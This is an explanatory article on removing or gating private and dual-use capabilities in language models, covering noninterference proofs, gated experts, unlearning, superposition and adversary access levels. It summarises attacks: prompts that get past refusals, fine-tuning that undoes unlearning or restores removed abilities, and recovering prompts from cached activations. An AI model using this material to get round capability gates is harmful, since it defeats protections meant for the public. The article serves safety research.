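# Separating private capabilities from a language model: cutting them out after training or training them behind a gate

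## What is private state in a language model, and why separate it?

Private state in a language model is the part of the model that its operator intends to use only for authorised requests. It might be what the model has learned about virology, which a vetted laboratory may use but the general public may not, or what it has learned from one newspaper's archive, which the newspaper may later want removed. In ordinary software, a programmer can keep private data in a separate file and lock it, but training a language model stores everything it learns in the same large collection of numbers. How far anyone can separate the private part afterwards is an open question, and the developer may have to set aside a place for it before training begins.

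### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its *parameters*, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from its parameters and a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next.

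Nearly all of today's language models are *transformers*, which stack many similar layers. Each token has a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from that list and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

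*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Here *h* is the residual stream as it enters the layer. *Attention* carries information from one token to another. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. It expands the stream into a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the list back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a *neuron*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates these two roles with the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge". Attention brings "Golden Gate" into the stream of the token "Bridge", and an MLP combines the two into a stronger signal for the Golden Gate Bridge.

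MLPs often retrieve facts, as Barez and colleagues note, so much of the research on separation concerns them. Because each neuron or MLP adds a term to a sum, anyone can delete one by dropping its term and the network will still run, but it is much harder to find out which abilities the deletion removed.

A *mixture-of-experts* layer replaces the single MLP with many, called experts, and a small *router* sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has one trillion parameters and activates 32 billion of them, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. Such models leave most of their parameters idle on any given token, so methods for running only part of a network already exist.

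In *pretraining*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make the true next token more probable across a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a smaller, chosen dataset. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and memory. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a pair of small matrices, called an *adapter*, whose product the software adds to one of the model's large matrices. An operator can attach or detach the adapter, so it is an obvious candidate for a private part.

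### Parameters or activations

"Private state" has no settled meaning. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, deal with parameters. They add a separately trained group of experts to a finished model and run those experts only for authorised requests. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, deals with activations and what they reveal about the user's text. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, mean notes that a chatbot keeps from one turn to the next without showing them to the user, such as the secret word in a game of hangman. Those notes go back into the model as part of its prompt, so keeping them private depends on the software around the network.

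Parameters hold what the model learned from its training data and are the same for every user. A secret in them usually concerns the developer or whoever wrote the data. Activations hold what the network is doing with one person's input, so a secret in them is often that person's. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, and describes those states as "the prompt in disguise". Bell concludes that any system that caches or logs activations is in effect storing a copy of what the user typed.

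The two kinds of private state also interact. Private parameters affect the model's activations, and serving systems commonly cache some of these to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Huang and Singh's system therefore labels each cache with the permission it was created under and does not reuse it under a different one.

### Why developers want a separation

Some knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. If a developer leaves this knowledge in a model, people can misuse it, but removing it makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

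Developers mostly deal with this by putting different safeguards around one network. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The 5.2 versions of November are arranged the same way, and organisations now apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Newsbricks reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. The usual safeguards, refusals and automatic filters, leave the knowledge in the model, and Roland and colleagues object that clever prompts can get past them.

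A developer could separate capabilities more cleanly by training a model from scratch for each group of users, leaving out the subjects that group isn't allowed to access. Roland and colleagues consider this the gold standard but far too expensive. Covering every combination of four sensitive subjects would require sixteen models.

Removal on request is a different problem, because the private part may be tiny and nobody knows in advance which part it will be. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) imagine a *New York Times* investigation into a company's environmental violations. If the newspaper demands its removal, the model should stop reproducing distinctive passages from the article and stop naming whistleblowers whom only this article identified. It should still be able to explain environmental regulation, which it learned from many other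 sources. Retraining without the article would achieve this, but each request would require a full training run.

An industry letter on Microsoft's site (2026) defines *open-weight models* as models that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. The downloaded files don't include the safeguards around a hosted model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls those safeguards "effectively meaningless" once the weights are released. A developer who wants to publish a model without some capability therefore has to remove that capability from the weights.

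Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing cyber-related data from its training. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model kept most of the ability, and the part it lost is unavailable to every user of the released model, including defenders. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, another developer of open-weight models, treats it as an unsolved research question whether choosing the training data or intervening later can reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge.

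Modular training, in which a developer trains a model with removable parts from the start, entered the public debate over open weights in July 2026. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic, which had not signed the industry letter, of wanting such bans to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's site that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worried about those with dangerous capabilities, because developers can hardly monitor them or apply guardrails to them, and nobody can withdraw weights after release.

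Amodei instead called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with limits on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He doubted the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said the opposite may be true in biology. He thought testing should show whether open models carry extra risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he named research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio among the promising methods. Roland and colleagues, who did this research, call it preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

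### Two routes and two claims

A *post-hoc method* is applied after ordinary training. The developer may look for the parameters that matter most to the private subject and delete them, or train the model further until it behaves as if it had never learned the subject, which is called *unlearning*. *Gated training* adds a switch, or *gate*, to the network during training. The gate steers which parameters learn from which data, and the prompt cannot control it.

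On either route a developer may be claiming one of two quite different things. Suppose a restaurant has a secret sauce and the owner keeps the recipe card in a locked cupboard. On some evenings the cupboard stays shut, and a camera can confirm that nobody opened it. This is *exclusion*. In a network the card corresponds to the *declared coordinates*, meaning the neurons, experts or weights that someone has named in advance as the private part, and the claim is that they took no part in a computation. (Exclusion is close kin to what security researchers call noninterference, the property that private data make no difference to what an outsider can observe.)

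*Extraction* is the claim that the kitchen cannot make the sauce without the card, and that the card contains what is needed to make it. The camera is no evidence for this, because cooks who have made the sauce every day for years can make it without the card.

An owner who starts to worry once the cooks already know the sauce has to make them forget it. A developer using a post-hoc method is in roughly the same position. If the owner had worried on opening day, one cook could have made the sauce alone behind a closed door, and the owner could now send that cook home. Gated training attempts this second arrangement, but it can also fail, because the other cooks may work out the sauce from their general knowledge of cooking.

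Huang and Singh, who are unusually explicit about what they claim, guarantee that an unauthorised request runs no private expert if the surrounding system works as specified. They do not claim that the public part lacks the same capability, since the attention layers and the original experts may already be able to do something similar.

### Who is trying to get in

How good a separation must be depends on what an adversary can access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort auditors' access into levels that also apply to attackers. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune. These definitions vary between papers. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and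 Black-Box Access* (2026), the grey-box investigator has a deployed system's logs and prompts but no access to the model's internals.

The adversary Huang and Singh have in mind can only send prompts, like anyone with a chatbot account. Such a user may pose as an administrator, vary a failed request, or exploit missing authorisation data, but cannot alter the weights, the policy or the server. Exclusion helps a good deal against this adversary, because no prompt can affect a gate that depends only on trusted account data. A prompt can still elicit anything the rest of the network can do.

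Someone who can read a model's activations, perhaps an employee with access to logs or a thief with a copied cache, may recover information that never appears in an answer. They can do this by training a *probe*, a small predictor, on the activations. Bell describes an existing algorithm that reconstructs the entire prompt from a single internal state, in time proportional to the prompt's length.

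An adversary who has downloaded or stolen the model can run it in software that leaves out the gate, so the private parameters have to be gone from the files. Even then, the attacker can fine-tune what remains. Roland and colleagues simulate this with 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, for each removed subject. They call this a limited adversary and expect that a better-equipped one would partly restore a capability even in a model that never saw the private data. OpenAI went further with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

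A result against one of these adversaries may not hold against another. Ghosal and colleagues tested a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books by a post-hoc method, and fewer than ten steps of further training undid the unlearning. A user who can only type prompts can't do that training. The adversary with the most access doesn't always have the advantage, either. Someone who holds the weights can compute activations for any prompt they write, but the weights contain no record of what another person typed last week, so an attacker would need that person's logs to find out.

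## What does switching off declared coordinates guarantee?

Switching off declared coordinates can guarantee that nothing stored in them affects the model's output. A short mathematical proof establishes this for every possible prompt. It does not establish whether the rest of the network can do the same job in another way.

### Noninterference

The guarantee is based on *noninterference*, a property from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed it in *Security Policies and Security Models* as a way to state what a secure system should achieve. In the version that Rushby (1992) gives in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, a secret group of users does not interfere with a public group if nothing the secret group does can influence what the public group later sees. If we delete the secret group's commands from any sequence and run the rest,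 the public group should see exactly the same outputs as before.

Older security models specified who could read or write which file. Rushby objects that a designer can follow such rules exactly and still build an obviously insecure system. Noninterference avoids this problem by specifying the result without prescribing a mechanism.

Lecture slides from Purdue University, *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, put the definition in terms of a single calculation. Let *f*(*x*, *z*) be a program with a private input *x* and a public input *z*. The private input does not interfere if

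*f*(*x*₀, *z*) = *f*(*x*₁, *z*)

for every *z* and every pair of values *x*₀ and *x*₁. One example in the slides is a program that returns *y* + *y* when *x* is positive and 2*y* otherwise. It reads *x*, but the output is the same either way, so *x* does not interfere. If the second branch returns 3*y* instead, the output gives away whether *x* was positive. A program can therefore read a private value without leaking it, although never reading it is the simplest way to be safe.

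According to the slides, nobody can enforce noninterference by watching one run of a program, because the definition compares runs with different private inputs. A developer has to argue for it from how the system is built.

### The proof for a network

For programs, *Stack-based access control and secure information flow* describes noninterference as a condition on two runs: if they start out agreeing on everything public, they must finish agreeing on everything public. This carries over easily to a neural network. Call the public numbers at layer *ℓ* *p*ₗ and the declared coordinates *s*ₗ, and suppose the network has this form, where *L* is the last layer:

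*p*ₗ₊₁ = *F*ₗ(*p*ₗ)

*s*ₗ₊₁ = *G*ₗ(*p*ₗ, *s*ₗ)

*y* = *R*(*p*_L)

The private part may take input from the public part, but not the reverse. The functions *F*ₗ and *R* use only public parameters.

Now run the network twice on the same prompt, with anything at all in the private part the second time: other activations, other private weights, or zeros. Mark the second run's values with a dash. At the start, *p*₀ = *p*₀′, because both come from the prompt alone. If *p*ₗ = *p*ₗ′ at some layer, then

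*p*ₗ₊₁ = *F*ₗ(*p*ₗ) = *F*ₗ(*p*ₗ′) = *p*ₗ₊₁′.

By induction the public numbers agree at every layer, so *y* = *y*′.

The same argument covers text generation. If both runs use the same random numbers to choose the next token, they choose the same token. That token is added to both prompts, and the same argument applies to the next token. Rushby proves a much more general result of this kind, the *unwinding theorem*, by induction on the number of commands.

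An ordinary transformer doesn't have this form, because its layers read the whole residual stream. Switching off the declared coordinates gives it this form by replacing every private number a public layer would have read with a fixed value, such as zero. The fixed value must not come from private data, because an average activation over confidential documents, for example, would carry some information about those documents. In Huang and Singh's design, private experts add their results to the shared stream only when the gate is open, so when it is closed, each new state depends only on public parts.

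### What breaks the guarantee

The proof fails if a public layer's input depends on anything private, even indirectly. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before an attention or MLP step, dividing its entries by a number computed from all of them. If some of those entries are declared coordinates, changing one of them changes the divisor and therefore every public entry. The operator has to set the declared entries to zero before the rescaling to prevent this.

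A shared cache breaks the first step of the induction. If the server keeps the activations from an authorised request, and an unauthorised request that begins with the same text reuses them, the second request starts from public numbers that the private part has already influenced. The permission labels on Huang and Singh's caches prevent this.

A router can leak private information even when it never sends a token to a private expert, because it is part of the public function *F*ₗ. If the router was trained on private data, *F*ₗ contains private information. The proof above still holds for the declared coordinates, but it doesn't guarantee that the data stays private. According to Purdue's slides, Goguen and Meseguer's model assumes that the system holds nothing sensitive at the start and that secrets enter only through commands. A language model trained on private text may violate this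 assumption before anyone prompts it.

Real servers add problems that the equations leave out. Ryan warns in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* that security properties tend to be lost when developers turn an abstract design into a working system in the usual step-by-step way. Huang and Singh's guarantee assumes that the identity service, routing code and cache manager all work correctly, and they do not analyse what an attacker could learn from timing or memory use.

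Even the equality *y* = *y*′ can fail for harmless reasons, because the way a server rounds numbers can depend on how it batches requests. In one of Huang and Singh's tests, no private expert ran, yet 99 of the denied model's 100 answers differed from those the public model gave in a separate run. They therefore check which experts ran and treat matching text only as supporting evidence.

### A network that rebuilds what it excludes

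The proof does not limit what the public functions compute, so they could include an exact copy of the private part. A tiny network shows how exclusion can be perfect and still leave the capability in place.

Suppose a network takes two independent fair coin tosses, *a* and *b*, each written as 0 or 1. Two of its three hidden units hold *a* and *b*, and the third holds *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. If we declare the third unit private and switch it off, the output layer reads the two public units and computes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which equals *a* XOR *b*.

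| *a* | *b* | Private unit (*a* XOR *b*) | Public output (*a* + *b* − 2*ab*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the private unit to 0, 1 or 700 doesn't change the output, because the output layer never uses that unit, so exclusion is exact. But on all four inputs, the output still equals the value the private unit would have held, so the remaining network has lost nothing and extraction has failed. An ordinary network can also do the multiplication. When *a* and *b* are coin tosses recorded as 0 or 1, *ab* equals max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which a single ReLU neuron can compute.

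Changing the private unit has no effect on the output, but the two are perfectly correlated because both depend on the same coins. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, draws a similar distinction between information flow, which depends on causes, and information sharing. He classes *nondeducibility*, a rival to noninterference, as information sharing. Nondeducibility requires that an observer can never rule out any value of the secret. Someone who sees *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 can rule out 0 for the private unit, so the example satisfies noninterference but not nondeducibility.

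The copy would also be easy to miss. Together, the public units *a* and *b* determine the private value completely, but knowing only one of them leaves the private unit equally likely to be 0 or 1. A developer who searched the public units one at a time would find no trace of the private value and might conclude that only the private unit held it.

Suppose instead that the private unit held a third coin toss, *c*, which the public units never received. No computation on *a* and *b* could then predict *c* correctly more than half the time, so switching off the private unit would remove information that the public units could not recover. The two cases differ in the information left in the public part, but the proof of exclusion is identical for both because it does not take that information into account.

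Many abilities of a language model resemble the XOR unit, because the public part receives the same prompt as the private part. If the private part works something out from the prompt, the public part often has the information to do so as well. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* only partly supports this comparison, because its proof that internal states preserve the prompt covers the complete state, not any chosen subset of its coordinates.

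An arbitrary fact is more like *c*. For example, nobody can work out a whistleblower's name from a question about the case, so excluding the private weights removes the name if training stored it only there. However, it is hard to be sure that training stored it nowhere else.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Huang and Singh separate three claims about a private module and call them non-equivalent.

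*Non-participation* means that the private module does not run on any unauthorised request. The developer can check this exclusion from the routing records.

*Training isolation* means that training the private module changed nothing else. Huang and Singh give only the private parameters to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and compare fingerprints of the public parameters before and after training. The public parameters still affect the whole model's error during this training, so the derivative of the error with respect to them need not be zero, but the optimiser never updates them. An unchanged public model keeps every ability it had before the private module was trained.

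*Capability separation* is a measured difference on a stated set of tasks *D*:

Δ_D = average over *x* in *D* of [*S*(*x*, private module on) − *S*(*x*, public model)],

where *S* is the score on task *x*. A positive value means that the private module helps on those tasks.

A developer can easily have one of these without the others. Suppose someone fine-tunes a whole network on virology papers and then puts a gate in front of some of its experts. Closing the gate stops those experts from running, but the public weights have learned virology too. Someone else might train only the private experts, leaving the public weights untouched, but a server bug could then run those experts for every user. A private module can also be well isolated and properly gated yet perform no better than the public model, as happened on one of Huang and Singh's tests.

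They also write that "no finite benchmark proves universal semantic absence". Non-participation and absence are both claims about every possible prompt, but only non-participation follows from the wiring. To show that a public model cannot answer virology questions, a tester would have to rule out every phrasing, language and chain of hints that might elicit an answer. For any finite list of test questions, a programmer could write a program that scores at chance on the list by guessing at random, yet answers all other questions correctly.

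A larger test gives only limited assurance. A model that can answer 3% of open-ended questions would still get 100 randomly chosen ones all wrong about one time in twenty, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Asking more questions of the same kind would narrow that margin but leave other kinds untested.

A large drop in score when the private experts are switched off also doesn't prove that the public model lacks the capability. On one set of tool-use tasks, Huang and Singh's model scored 72.0% with the private experts and 50.7% without them, so the public model could still do about half the tasks.

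*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) deals with this by including the limits of the test in the claim. A model has *behavioural separation* on a subject if its average accuracy on a declared set of questions is at most a small margin above chance. It has *representational separation* if no probe from a declared class can read the answers from its internal state with accuracy more than a small margin above chance. If the model's own output layer is among the probes, representational separation implies behavioural separation. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can represent the right answer internally without outputting it.

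The coin example shows how much the result depends on the declared class. A replacement output layer that always answers 0 is right half the time, which is chance, so behavioural separation is perfect. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the public units with a threshold, can be right on three of the four inputs, and adding one hidden neuron makes it right on all four. A tester who allowed only linear probes would therefore underestimate what the network still holds. Vanagas and colleagues also give guarantees only on average over the declared questions, and leave a worst-case guarantee as an open problem.

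### Guarantees about training data

A developer can ask for more than silence from the declared coordinates and require that the private *data* make no difference to the output. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, define noninterference in this way. Their example is a company that wants to train a coding assistant on all its repositories, although each engineer may see only some of them. They divide the training data *D* into *security domains*, such as one repository each, and give every user a list *A* of permitted domains. If two datasets *D* and *D*′ are identical on the permitted domains, then for every prompt *x*

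*M*_D(*A*, *x*) = *M*_D′(*A*, *x*),

where *M*_D is the model trained on *D* and both sides are probability distributions over outputs. In other words, the company could have trained on completely different forbidden files and this engineer would never notice.

A model with a learned router will generally fail this test. Suppose a router trains on everyone's files and learns from the acquisitions team's files that "Heron" relates to finance. When an engineer with no access to those files types "Heron", the router activates the finance expert, which she is allowed to use. No forbidden expert has run, but the output is different from what it would have been without the acquisitions files. Both the choice of experts and the weights the router gives them can leak information.

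Tiwari and colleagues start from a model pretrained on public data and train a small block of extra layers, or expert, for each domain, using only that domain's data. The software chooses experts without a learned router. For each request, it uses a separate public model to turn a sample of the user's text into a list of numbers, compares that list with a similar one for each permitted domain, and runs the few closest experts (three by default). It then combines their predictions according to how well each expert has predicted the text so far. None of these calculations involve forbidden domains. With the experts running in parallel, responses took at most 1.9% longer than an ordinary model's.

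There is also a faster version for large numbers of domains, which sorts the domains into clusters in advance and searches only the nearest cluster. It computes each cluster's centre from permitted domains alone. But the sorting uses every domain, so changing a forbidden one could change which permitted domains share a cluster, and therefore which experts run. By the strict definition this looks like a leak, though probably a small one. The slower version, which compares the text with each permitted domain directly, doesn't have this problem.

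In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (October 2026) proved a similar theorem for models that draw on a personal archive of diaries, messages and earlier AI output. A policy selects which records the model may use for a given question. If the policy selects the same records from two archives, the outputs have the same probabilities, provided that the system computes outputs only from the policy, the question, the selected records and unrelated random numbers. The proof gives both runs the same random numbers and uses induction over the steps.

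Alpay and Alpay call this "a sufficient architecture, not an automatic property of a language model". A search tool breaks the condition if excluded text can change which permitted records it finds. A shared network already trained on the excluded text also breaks the condition, and filtering the prompt afterwards doesn't restore it. If the model keeps learning, each update must also depend only on permitted records.

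Alpay and Alpay ran a small experiment comparing labelling records by their source with leaving some of them out. They gave a model of about half a billion parameters 32 invented cases, each asked twice, and added summaries that contradicted the original records. With no summary, the model answered 45 out of 64 correctly. When the prompt only labelled the summaries as an assistant's, this fell to 34 with one copy and 32 with five. When a gate removed the summaries first, the number stayed at 45 because the prompts were identical to those with no summary, so Alpay and Alpay don't count it as evidence that the model had learned to resist them. The other 19 answers were still wrong, because keeping text out of a computation doesn't guarantee a correct result.

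Even a guarantee about training data doesn't remove a capability. Tiwari and colleagues measured how well their system predicted text from domains that the user was not allowed to access. When the matching domain could be among the permitted ones, the best improvement over the public model was about 40% on Reddit comments and 63% on Python code. When they excluded it, the best improvement fell by only 8% and 4%. Enough other experts could almost fully make up for the missing one. The forbidden comments and code had no influence on these predictions, but the model had learned much the same thing from other people's comments and code.

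## Why does ordinary training spread a capability through the network?

Ordinary training adjusts every parameter that can reduce the model's error, wherever it sits in the network, and nothing in the procedure rewards keeping an ability in one place. An ability therefore tends to spread across many parameters, each of which tends to serve many other abilities too. Even a model with only two weights can show this spreading.

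### Two weights

Let the model be

*y* = *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*

and let the target be *y* = *x*. Any two weights that add up to 1 do the job perfectly. Both start at zero, and *gradient descent*, the basic algorithm behind the training of neural networks, adjusts them. At each step it works out how the error changes with each weight and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces it. If the error is ½(*y* − *x*)², its slope with respect to *w*₁ is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)*x*², and its slope with respect to *w*₂ is exactly the same.

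Suppose the training example is *x* = 1 and the step size is 0.25. Each step then adds 0.25 × (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂) to every trainable weight.

| Step | *w*₁ and *w*₂ if both learn | *w*₁ and *w*₂ if only *w*₂ learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0 and 0.4375 |
| 3 | 0.4375 and 0.4375 | 0 and 0.578 |
| Limit | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

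Both finished models compute *y* = *x*, so their outputs are identical. But deleting *w*₂ removes half the ability from the model in which both weights learned, leaving *y* = 0.5*x*, and all of it from the other model, leaving *y* = 0. If a hundred weights learned together from zero, each would reach 0.01, and deleting one would reduce the output by 1%.

A language model that loses half the signal for a capability may keep more than half of the capability. Suppose the correct token's score is 4 points above the next-highest score, and a deletion halves that lead. The correct token is still the most probable one, so a test that counts correct answers would show no loss.

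Ordinary training can put the whole ability in one weight, but only if the weights happen to start the right distance apart, and in a real network the starting values are random. Because the two slopes are equal, the weights always move by the same amount and the gap between them never changes. If they had started at −0.5 and 0.5, they would have finished at 0 and 1, the same result as training *w*₂ alone.

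Freezing *w*₁ is about the simplest form of gated training. It works here because the model has nothing else to learn. If *w*₁ were trained on other data that also required *y* = *x*, it would learn the ability from them.

### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

In the linear parts of a network, it isn't even a well-defined question which number holds an ability. Suppose a layer produces two hidden numbers, *h*₁ for a general ability and *h*₂ for a private one, and the next layer reads both. We can rotate this pair by 45 degrees:

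*u*₁ = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2

*u*₂ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2

The next layer can undo the rotation, because *h*₁ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 and *h*₂ = (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/√2. If we fold the rotation into the first layer's weights and its inverse into the next layer's weights, we get a network with different weights that gives the same output for every input.

In the original version, setting *h*₂ to zero removes the private number and leaves the general one unchanged. In the rotated version, setting *u*₂ to zero makes the next layer recover (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2 instead of *h*₁, and (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/2 instead of *h*₂, so each number is halved and mixed with the other.

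The same trick works in any number of dimensions. If one layer multiplies by a matrix *A* and the next by *B*, and *R* is any rotation, then replacing them with *RA* and *BR*ᵀ leaves the output unchanged, since *BR*ᵀ*RA* = *BA*. Choi, in *Secret Coordinates*, proposes that developers protect open-weight models by applying a secret rotation before publishing the weights, so that only someone who knew the rotation could easily edit the original units. Suppose an edit rescales each of *d* hidden units by its own factor, leaving aside any rescaling common to all of them. Choi proves that after a random rotation, someone who rescales the new units one by one can reproduce on average only 2/(*d* + 2) of that edit, measured by squared size, or about 0.2% with 1,000 units.

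The rotation hides the edit, but the edit is still possible. Deleting *h*₂ from the rotated network means removing a single direction, (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/√2, and anyone who finds that direction can remove it cleanly. Choi makes the general point that an outsider who can change all the weights of a layer together needs an edit of no higher rank (no more independent directions) than before. So a developer who finds no private neuron can't conclude that the private ability is inseparable.

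The neurons inside an MLP allow much less of this freedom, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves the pair (0, 1) unchanged. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get about (−0.71, 0.71). ReLU turns this into (0, 0.71), and rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). A developer can still reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, but generally can't mix neurons without changing what the network does.

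This makes MLP neurons a more promising place to look for removable parts than the insides of attention layers, where, as Choi notes, exact changes of basis exist. A single neuron may still stand for more than one thing.

### Superposition and entanglement

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. For example, activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", while 1 and 0.5 mean "apple".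 The network can sometimes confuse concepts, since "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". Superposition therefore causes the least confusion when the concepts rarely occur together.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87), so that their directions are 120 degrees apart. If B is private and we try to delete it by switching off the second neuron, A is unharmed but B and C both become (−0.5, 0). Later layers can still detect that B or C is present but cannot distinguish them, so the deletion damages C as much as B.

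Removing B's direction works better. A and C each keep about 87% of their strength, and later layers can still distinguish them because they now point in opposite directions. A network with thousands of neurons can hold many nearly perpendicular directions, so removing one would weaken each of the others less. But a developer who wants to remove virology has to find far more than one direction.

Superposition is only one source of *entanglement*, the use of the same parameters for private and general abilities. In superposition, unrelated concepts share neurons because the network has fewer neurons than concepts. Related abilities would share parameters even in a network with unlimited space, because they need the same intermediate results. For example, answering a question about a virus also requires knowledge of cells, proteins and English grammar. Ordinary training does not reward learning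 a second copy of grammar just for virology.

Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its account of the research on modular training with AE Studio. It says some dual-use capabilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including modular training and filtering the training data, can separate them cleanly.

### Memorised text

Even a memorised passage is often hard to remove from a model after training, although it should be easier to remove than a subject such as virology because general abilities hardly depend on any one passage. In a controlled experiment reported in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan found that this difficulty arose when the memorised text resembled ordinary language, because the model's memory of it became entangled with its general language abilities.

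A likely reason is that a model can already partly predict a plausible sentence. Its grammar and general associations narrow the next word down to a few candidates, so training only has to make the right one more likely, which it can do with small changes to parameters that the model uses all the time. Grammar and general associations would not help the model predict a string of random characters.

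Later work by Ghosal and colleagues on removable sources describes how this happens during training. Consider a fact that appears in only one document. Each time the model trains on that document, gradient descent updates the shared neurons to help predict the fact, but updates from every other document then interfere. A neuron that is active for only a few documents gets the same updates towards the fact with much less interference, so it learns the fact sooner. Once the model predicts the fact correctly, there is no error left to correct, so the shared neurons stop being updated towards the fact and what they had learned of it fades.

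An ordinary network has no neurons reserved for a particular source. Its shared parameters have to keep learning a fact until the model gets it right, and they are also used for all the other documents. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this by assigning reserved neurons to each source.

They also measured the entanglement by trying to remove knowledge, applying two standard unlearning methods to single Wikipedia articles for up to five passes over each. They tracked the probability the model assigned to correct answers relative to plausible wrong ones. This fell for facts that appeared only in the target article, but it fell at about the same rate for facts shared with similar articles. The methods could not separate knowledge that depended on the target article from knowledge the model would have had without it. The experiment covered only these two methods, and a more selective one might do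 better.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In the early 2020s, researchers used *causal tracing* to look for where a model stores a fact, so that they could change it there. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and added noise to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brought "Paris" back, the fact seemed to be stored there, so that layer became the obvious place to edit.

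Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by comparing the tracing results with how well edits worked at different layers. For replacing one fact with another, the tracing results did not help identify the best MLP layer to edit. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact. In one variant, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

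The result was surprising at the time, but the two-weight model suggests how it can happen. After ordinary training, both weights are 0.5. Changing *w*₂ to −0.5 makes the output zero for every input, which suppresses the ability completely. But *w*₁ still holds half of the ability, and *w*₂ only cancels it. If somebody later deletes *w*₂, that half comes back.

Each layer of a transformer adds to a running sum, so edits in many different places can change the model's answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a fact is stored. It is also poor evidence that the fact has been removed, because the original contribution to the answer may still be in the network.

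### Are neurons already separable?

In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued that neurons are far easier to understand than most researchers had believed. This revived the hope, described in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that developers who understood a model well enough could simply deactivate its undesirable parts. That would work only if removing the neurons behind a private ability eliminated that ability and left the general abilities intact.

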